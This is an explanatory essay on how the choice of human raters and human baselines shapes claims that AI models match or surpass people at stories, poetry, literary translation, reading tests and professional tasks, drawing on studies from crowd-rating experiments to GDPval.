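*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowd workers with three English teachers. Both groups used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate 200 human stories from the same Reddit forum and 200 by GPT-2, all cut to 150 words or fewer. The table shows how much higher the human stories scored. In the first row, the scores for human stories are averages over three groups of workers, who did the task on different days.

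| Raters | Presentation | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | separate | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Crowd workers | side by side | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers | separate | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

On the third day, workers scored the human stories at 3.46 for relevance and 3.42 for likability, compared with 3.44 and 3.42 for GPT-2's. A team that had run the study only on that day could have reported that GPT-2 matched human writers on both qualities. Neither group of raters saw much difference in grammar between the human and GPT-2 stories.

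GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt, which any careful reader can notice, so taste does not explain why the workers rated human and GPT-2 stories almost equally relevant. When workers saw a human story and a machine story together, they favored the human stories by about two-thirds of the teachers' margin, with no extra training. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that people who see only incoherent stories start to grade them generously.

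Many workers also barely read the stories. Dropping workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story would have removed about 42% of the ratings. On the second day, dropping them raised the coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. Much of the gap between workers and teachers may therefore be due to effort rather than skill.

The same three teachers rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, so they could compare the two from memory. The workers could not, because different workers rated each set. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) addressed this difference by having three other teachers rate all 400 stories in random order. They still preferred the human stories except, again, on grammar.

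The teachers agreed well above chance on relevance but no better than chance on likability, so professional experience with writing evidently did not give them the same taste in stories.

### Poems that readers preferred to Shakespeare's

The best-known result on poetry comes from Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*. In their first experiment, non-expert readers guessed whether a famous poet or ChatGPT 3.5 had written each poem. Only 46.6% of their 16,340 guesses were right, significantly worse than chance. They judged ChatGPT's poems to be human-written more often than they did the real poets' poems.

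In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty and rhythm. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and five were ChatGPT's imitations of other poets. The 230 people who weren't told who wrote the poems rated ChatGPT's more favourably.

Porter and Machery suggest that non-experts like the machine's poems because they are simpler and so easier to understand, and that these readers mistake the complexity of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine.

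Under this explanation, some readers may understand both poems and prefer the simpler one, which is a matter of taste. Others may misread a difficult line as nonsense, much as a rater with weak Chinese might misread a source text. Some misreading is likely with Chaucer, whose English is more than 600 years old. The ratings can't distinguish taste from misreading, but researchers could give readers notes on the poems and ask them again. When Zouhar and colleagues explained the difficulties in short texts to people rating translations, the scores changed a great deal.

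Marginal Revolution (2024), an economics blog, held that "the poor quality of human taste" did not much reduce the importance of the result. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, attacked the poems themselves. Both can be right, because the first view is about what people like and the second is about craft. But Davis is a computer scientist and knew which poems were ChatGPT's, so his verdict is no substitute for blind ratings by poets.

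Rating poems one at a time also hides repetition across them. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* cites research that found machine poetry less varied than human poetry in rhyme and meaning. A reader might enjoy one such poem but tire of them after reading several.

Readers' beliefs about authorship can also affect their ratings. According to Nature Asia, people in the second experiment who thought they were reading AI-generated poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the qualities than those who thought a person had written them, whoever the real author was. But *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that the human label also named a well-known poet, so the poet's reputation may explain part of the difference. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no significant effect of labels on ratings of short fiction. Stories averaged 4.72 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label, but with roughly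 250 readers, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

### Professional judges of short stories

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) tested the third claim, about craft. Eight people with professional experience or training in creative writing helped design 14 yes-or-no tests for a short story. One is "Does the writer make the fictional world believable at the sensory level?" Others concern pacing, the ending, character and originality.

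Ten other experts, including literary agents and creative writing teachers, then judged 12 stories from *The New Yorker* and 36 by language models. They read the stories in groups of four that shared a plot, without seeing the authors' names. Three experts judged each story.

| Writer | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| *New Yorker* authors | 84.7% |
| Claude 1.3 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4 | 27.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% |

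The experts ranked the human story first in 89% of the groups. They agreed only moderately on individual tests (kappa of 0.41), but their counts of the tests each story passed correlated at 0.69. Experts can therefore judge craft fairly consistently even when they disagree about the details.

The comparison was demanding, because few working writers publish in *The New Yorker*. The experts attributed more than 80% of the stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to a machine, so the comparison was not fully blind in practice, and any dislike of machine writing could have lowered the scores. The models are several generations old. No general readers took part, so the study cannot show whether non-experts would have missed the difference.

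### When trained writers preferred the machine

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, did compare the two groups. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all current or former students of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They paid the writers $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words, written with no time limit in the style of one of 50 prize-winning authors.

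GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task using the writers' instructions, which included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the content. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also tested a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on that author's complete books.

The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. Writers never judged pairs that included their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the machine excerpt. The figures for prompted models are calculated from the published odds ratios.

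| Machine text | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted | better written | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned | better written | 58% | 70% |

Every preference except the 51% is statistically significant. The two groups had opposite preferences on the quality of prompted text, and only the general readers' choices would count as superhuman performance. When the model was fine-tuned, the trained writers preferred its text too. Their preference on quality was modest, with a confidence interval from about 52% to 63%, though the published odds ratio of 1.87 makes it look larger.

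*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives more lopsided figures for the same 28 writers, with the same reversal. The experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the model was prompted, and the model's writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures may count which excerpt won each pair instead of individual votes.

The groups also gave different reasons for their choices. General readers mostly praised writing that flowed well and was easy to follow, while the writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and sentence structure. The writers agreed with one another moderately to well, with kappas between 0.41 and 0.67, compared with 0.08 to 0.26 for the general readers. The writers may have agreed more because they had similar training or because they were better at judging quality. The general readers may have had more varied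 tastes or read less carefully.

The writers disliked prompted text partly for its recognisable machine style, which fine-tuning largely removed. The detection program Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The writers chose prompted excerpts less often when Pangram scored them higher, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of this link. General readers did not penalise detectable text.

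The experts judged a narrow task in which both the models and the human writers imitated another author, so the result does not show that the models can develop a distinctive voice. The fine-tuned models had been trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 short passages and a description. There were also only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, one for each author, and each was compared with three human ones.

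A 450-word passage is too short to test whether a writer can sustain a plot. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that long fiction is still difficult for language models. It also reports preliminary findings that the same model wrote markedly different complete novels depending on the prompts and working methods.

Unpaid general readers have also preferred short machine passages. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the machine's text. With that many readers, 54% is far beyond chance but still close to an even split. The result is reasonable evidence of what those readers liked, but not of how well crafted the text was.

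### Students and professional translators as judges

A literary translator has to convey both meaning and style, so errors and taste both matter. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2024) compared published human translations with the output of nine machine systems on 188 paragraphs from literary works. The languages were English, German and Chinese. Four students marked errors with MQM, scored each translation from 0 to 6, and picked the best and worst translations from a small set. Four professional translators, two of them literary translators, scored a smaller sample on the same 0-to-6 scale.

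The table shows how often each group put the human translation above the leading machine systems, which included GPT-4o, Google Translate and DeepL.

| Languages | Students: MQM | Students: 0–6 | Students: best and worst | Professionals: 0–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 60.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 100% |
| English to German | 35.0% | 60.0% | 86.7% | 83.3% |
| English to Chinese | 45.8% | 25.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
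| German to Chinese | 30.0% | 25.0% | 95.0% | none |
| Average | 42.7% | 42.5% | 82.1% | 94.4% |

The averages on the 0-to-6 scale slightly exaggerate the effect of expertise, because no professional rated the last pair. Over the three pairs that both groups rated, the students preferred the human translation 48% of the time and the professionals 94%. The gap is still very large, but it comes from only a handful of people, and each professional worked for only 6 to 10 hours.

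A lack of skill is less likely to be the only explanation, because the same students chose the human translation 82% of the time when they had to pick the best one. Ties explain part of the change, since the students could give two translations the same score but couldn't pick both as the best. Direct comparison may also have helped the students notice differences, as it helped the crowd workers who rated stories side by side.

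Both groups ranked human translation first on average. The professionals put it 1.8 points above GPT-4o on the 0-to-6 scale, while the students put it 0.4 points above. The less experienced raters gave human translation a smaller lead but did not reverse the ranking, as in several of the news translation studies.

Zhang, Zhao and Eger call a rating method adequate if it ranks human translations above machine ones. They assume that experienced translators are better than machines, so this measure cannot test whether they are. A professional who preferred human translations out of loyalty would score as a good judge. The raters' preferences are still evidence, but the claim that students "misjudged" the translations depends on that same assumption.

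Professionals gave a reason to distrust error counts, which is that MQM can penalise literary translators for leaving something out or changing the meaning slightly to achieve a better effect. The students found no errors in 16.6% of GPT-4o's translations, yet these fell short of the human versions in wording or style. The fiction translations that scored highly at WMT in 2025 may have the same weakness.

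### Readers of new novels

In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) tested both guessing and preference with the same people, using much longer texts. They hired 15 avid readers, who reported reading 12 to 120 books a year. The readers were not professional translators, so they count as non-expert raters.

Each reader received the openings of two recent novels, about 8,000 words each, in two English versions. One was the published translation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, working as agents, translated, reviewed and revised the text to produce the other. The 15 novels were originally published in French, Polish or Japanese, and two people read each one.

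After reading both versions in full, the readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 comparisons, which is not a significant majority. They identified the machine's version in 17 of 30, about what they would get by guessing. At least a day later, they compared the same texts in passages of about 300 words. They preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%), a significant result even after allowing for repeated judgments by the same people.

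These readers could not tell which version came from a machine, but on close reading they preferred the human one. A headline based only on their guesses would have suggested parity and left out that preference.

The readers' guesses about authorship closely followed their preferences. In 28 of the 30 comparisons, they thought a person had produced the version they liked better. All 11 who preferred the machine's version believed it was human, so they all guessed wrong. The 17 correct guesses all came from readers who preferred the human translation. If readers of poetry reason in the same way, the below-chance guessing in Porter and Machery's study is largely another sign that people liked the machine's poems, and it adds little independent evidence.

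Readers highlighted 101 words per thousand as poor in the machine translations and 43 in the human ones. The defects in the machine translations included awkward sentence structure and places where readers could not follow who was speaking. The quality of the machine translations also varied more within a book, so a short extract could easily miss the poor passages. About 42% of the machine's passages had at least 100 poor words per thousand, compared with 12% of the human translators' passages.

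Readers' tastes still differed. The two readers of a book preferred the same full version in only 6 of 15 cases, although they agreed on 64% of the short passages. The results also depended on the book. Readers chose the machine's version in 4% of the passages from one novel and 88% of those from another, *Hooked*, and both readers of *Hooked* preferred the machine's version. Ferstler and colleagues take this as a sign that a published human translation can fall short.

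All the automatic scoring methods they tried, including one with a language model as the judge, gave higher scores to the machine translations, so none of them would have predicted what these readers preferred.

The readers judged only the English, so they could have approved of a vivid sentence that changed the author's meaning. Checking for such changes would require literary translators who could read the originals.

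## Who supplies the human score

A machine can beat a human score because the people who produced it were hurried, badly paid or untrained. The crowdsourced reference in Microsoft's 2018 test was a weak baseline, and so were the news summaries that GPT-3 first outscored.

A weak human baseline also makes the raters' mistakes matter more. In the earlier rating model, the human translator made 0.5 meaning errors per sentence and the machine made 1.0. If the translator had rushed and made 0.7, a rater who noticed every error would still put the human ahead, but by 0.10 points instead of 0.30. The human would lose that lead with any rater who noticed less than two-thirds of the meaning errors, compared with 40% before. If the translator made 1.0 meaning errors, as many as the machine, the machine would win even with a rater who noticed every error.

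### Crowd workers as the human standard

The clearest evidence about weak human baselines comes from reading tests, where a program checks each answer against a key, without raters. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had produced the human scores for two well-known examples, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. SuperGLUE is a set of ten English tests, such as answering a yes-or-no question about a passage. In SQuAD, readers highlight the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question.

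By 2023, models had beaten the human score on six of SuperGLUE's ten tests. People ranked eighth on its overall leaderboard and 30th on SQuAD 2.0's. How the human scores were obtained is still instructive, though those models are long out of date. The table covers four of the six SuperGLUE tests where models scored higher than people.

| Test | Who set the human score | Hourly pay | Human score | Best machine |
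|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 2,257 crowd workers | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| MultiRC | 4 native speakers | unknown | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| RTE | 5 hired annotators per question | $17.00 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| BoolQ | 5 crowd workers per question | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |

Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains part of the large gap on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but the tests differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The best-paid workers also scored below the models on BoolQ, though they got every question right on two other tests.

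SQuAD's designers advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, for $9 an hour. They took one worker's answer as the human answer and compared it with the other workers' answers. If one worker highlights "in 1066" and the rest highlight "1066", a strict comparison counts a correct answer as a mistake. Machines led people by 8.3 points on this strict measure. In SQuAD's second version, workers had a minute per question and the human answer was decided by majority vote. Machines led by 4.1 points on that version.

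On most of the SuperGLUE tests, machines were scored on the full test and people on a small sample of it. For BoolQ, the sample was 100 questions, about 3% of the total. People scored 89%, with a standard error of about 3 points, so the machine's lead of 3.4 points could easily be due to chance. By the definitions used for translation, the BoolQ result would count as human parity, not as superhuman.

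Some of the answer keys were also wrong. One question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage says shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the answer in the key is yes. Another key accepts "mass of the object" but rejects "the object's mass". A careful reader loses points on such questions, much as a good translation lost points at WMT when the reference translation was worse.

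Programs can do better than careful readers on these tests because they learn from thousands of questions written in the same way. In several tests of whether one sentence follows from another, programs did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence. Crowd workers had often written the false statements by just adding a negative word, and the programs had learned to associate such words with false statements.

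Declerck and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance on these tests. They add that there was no good evidence against it either, because nobody had tested people under the right conditions.

### What carries over to writing

SuperGLUE and SQuAD mostly measure comprehension, and Declerck and colleagues discuss translation and other writing only briefly. Their points about pay, time and the number of test items apply to writing with little change. Their point about answer keys needs adapting because a story or a translation has no key. A rater decides what counts as a mistake, and the rater's errors can distort scores as errors in a key would.

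The human score also depends more on the individual when the task is writing. A vote among five people on a yes-or-no question is usually more accurate than a typical single answer. Translations can't be combined that way, so the human translation in a comparison is normally one person's work, and the result can depend on who that person is, as it did with Toral's German articles.

A reader can judge a human baseline only if the researchers describe it. Declerck and colleagues recommend reporting the number of participants, how they were recruited and trained, what they knew and how much they were paid. They also recommend publishing each participant's answers so that others can recalculate the human score or compare the best participants with the worst.

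*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, makes similar demands. It asks developers to give:

- the number of people in the human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited
- their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's
- the conditions they worked under, including the resources they could use
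- if there was no human baseline, the reason why one would be inappropriate or infeasible

A companion paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. The list would apply equally well to writing tests. The item on resources is especially important for those tests, because a "human" translation may now be a corrected machine translation.

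### Practitioners as both writers and judges

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark uses experienced practitioners on both sides of the comparison. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, editors and mechanical engineers. A practitioner supplied each task from real work, along with the finished document, spreadsheet or other product. In one task, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn rough notes and screenshots into a formatted guide to handling reservations.

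The practitioners had 14 years of experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than a tenth of applicants. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the human work took almost seven hours per task on average, whereas SQuAD's workers had 24 seconds per question.

Other practitioners from the same occupation then compared the human's work with a model's, both unlabeled, and explained their choice in writing. Graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they saw it. Each model did every task three times and three people graded each attempt, which gives 1,980 verdicts per model, but these cover only 220 tasks, five for each occupation.

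The graders could sometimes guess which product came from a machine. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the text unchanged.

Two graders of the same product agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half agreement. But they would have agreed 50% of the time by flipping a coin between the human and the machine, and 56% by guessing among win, tie and loss. Correcting for chance, as kappa does, gives roughly 0.34 to 0.42, which is about the upper end of the range for WMT's raters between 2011 and 2014. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easy to tell apart from a person's, so it was probably lower when the model and the human were closely matched. Averaging 1,980 verdicts removes most of this noise,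 but not any bias that the graders share.

### From near parity to a clear lead

The best model in the 2025 paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the practitioner's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI built the benchmark and a competitor's model came top, which is some reassurance that the test did not favour OpenAI's models.

Claude did best on appearance, such as page layout and slide design, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy and following instructions. Expert graders therefore gave considerable weight to how the work looked. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files for visual faults and other errors, its win rate rose by five percentage points. Bad formatting makes a report less useful, so it is partly fair to grade on appearance, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the work is more accurate.

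Progress since then has been fast. A 2026 conference presentation of *GDPval* put the top model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gave the following scores.

| Model | Wins or ties against practitioners |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

If these scores come from the 220 public tasks, each has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the order of the first five means little. The gap between those five and the 2025 score of 47.6% is far too large to be due to chance.

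OpenAI has not kept reporting the score for every model. According to EconoTimes (2026), it gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

The presentation calls 50% the parity line, which favors the model because ties count toward it. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 50% reaches the line, even though it loses to people more often than it wins. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, avoids this problem by showing only wins in its main chart, with wins plus ties as an option where the data allow.

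GDPval-AA scores are easy to confuse with these. GDPval-AA, listed in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, ranks models on GDPval tasks using Elo, a rating system from chess. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points. Because these Elo scores only compare models with each other, they can't show whether any model does better than a person.

### What a win on GDPval leaves out

The results support the claim that, on self-contained computer tasks with clear instructions, practitioners now usually rate the best models' work at least as highly as an experienced colleague's. Non-expert raters and baselines from poorly paid workers can't explain this.

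But jobs involve more than such tasks. GDPval excludes work that depends on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. It also gives the model everything it needs at the start. In an earlier version of the test, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, so that the model had to work out more for itself, and GPT-5 did worse. In the 2025 results, models also did worse on tasks that took people longer.

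A win rate also counts all losses equally. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more practitioners to rate GPT-5's work on tasks it had lost. They rated the work acceptable but weaker than the human's about half the time, preferred it 23% of the time, and rated it bad or catastrophic 29% of the time. About 3% of all these ratings were catastrophic, for mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. That would be fewer than two in every hundred of GPT-5's products overall, but one such mistake could do more harm than many small wins do good. The follow-up covered only GPT-5's losses, so it gives no comparable rate for the human work.

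It is also uncertain how well GDPval predicts usefulness at work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compared improvements on the benchmark with growth in business use. Frontier models' share of use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, as reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about 15% of the time.

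The impression that a model does expert-level work can depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) consider it a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy. Their benchmark uses harder tasks from fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and the best model scored 12% in November 2026. That low score doesn't show that people would do better on the same tasks.

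### Results that need no raters

Some claims about machines don't depend on anyone's opinion of the output. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal version of GPT-5.5 had helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers. A Ramsey number is the size a network must reach before one of two patterns has to appear. For example, any group of six people must include either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers, but a group of five might not. The proof concerned how these numbers grow as the patterns get larger, in cases where the two patterns differ in size.

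Lean, a program that checks proofs, later verified the result. A proof written for Lean states every step in a formal language, and the program accepts it only if each step follows from the rules. No person judges the steps, so a gap can't be missed because the writing is fluent or the reader is tired or unqualified.

The human baseline is also simpler in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as having helped to solve long-standing open problems. The human score on an open problem is already known, since nobody has solved it, but how much a solution means still depends on how hard people had tried to find one.

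People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original question and decide whether the result is interesting. Testing a claim that a machine's proofs are clearer than a mathematician's would require human raters who can follow the mathematics.

Tests with an answer key fall between proofs and essays. They need no raters, but the key can be wrong and the test conditions can differ. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the standard software setup and 99.9% with one adapted to the provider's models. To compare the model fairly with people, researchers would have to determine which setup is closer to the conditions people had.

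Professional work often mixes questions that software can check with questions that need expert judgment. Software can check the sums in a financial plan, but someone who knows the job has to decide whether the plan suits the client.

### Reading a current claim

AI companies now make claims of this kind when they launch products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards". GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% on GDPval is a convenient example because the benchmark's method is public.

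GDPval's method calls for grading by practitioners in the relevant occupation. The benchmark also has an automatic grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with practitioners 66% of the time and did worse on the output of OpenAI's more capable models. Its grades for another OpenAI model would be much weaker evidence than practitioners' grades, so the 84.9% should be given full weight only if practitioners did the grading.

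For each task, the model's work was compared with that of one practitioner, usually with long experience. That is a far better baseline than a crowd worker, but it is still a single attempt by one person. The practitioner also supplied the task and so knew exactly what it required, which probably helped them. Entering a second practitioner's work in the same blind test would show what score a competent colleague gets. If that colleague also lost to the task's author more often than not, 50% would be too high a bar for parity.

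Graders chose the product they thought was better overall. They did not have to list every error, as translators do under MQM, and appearance influenced them. An attractive spreadsheet with a wrong formula could win if the grader didn't open the cell. Graders with the right expertise and more than an hour to spend are less likely than crowd workers to miss such an error, but the win rate alone doesn't measure how often they miss one.

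The score counts ties as successes, so it doesn't distinguish parity from a superhuman result. But people won only 15.1% of the comparisons, which would be about 33 wins on 220 tasks with one verdict each. The model would then need about 51 wins for a statistically significant lead, and it would fall short only if graders had called a tie on more than about 62% of the tasks. With fewer ties, the result counts as superhuman performance on these tasks, and an equivalence test would be unnecessary.
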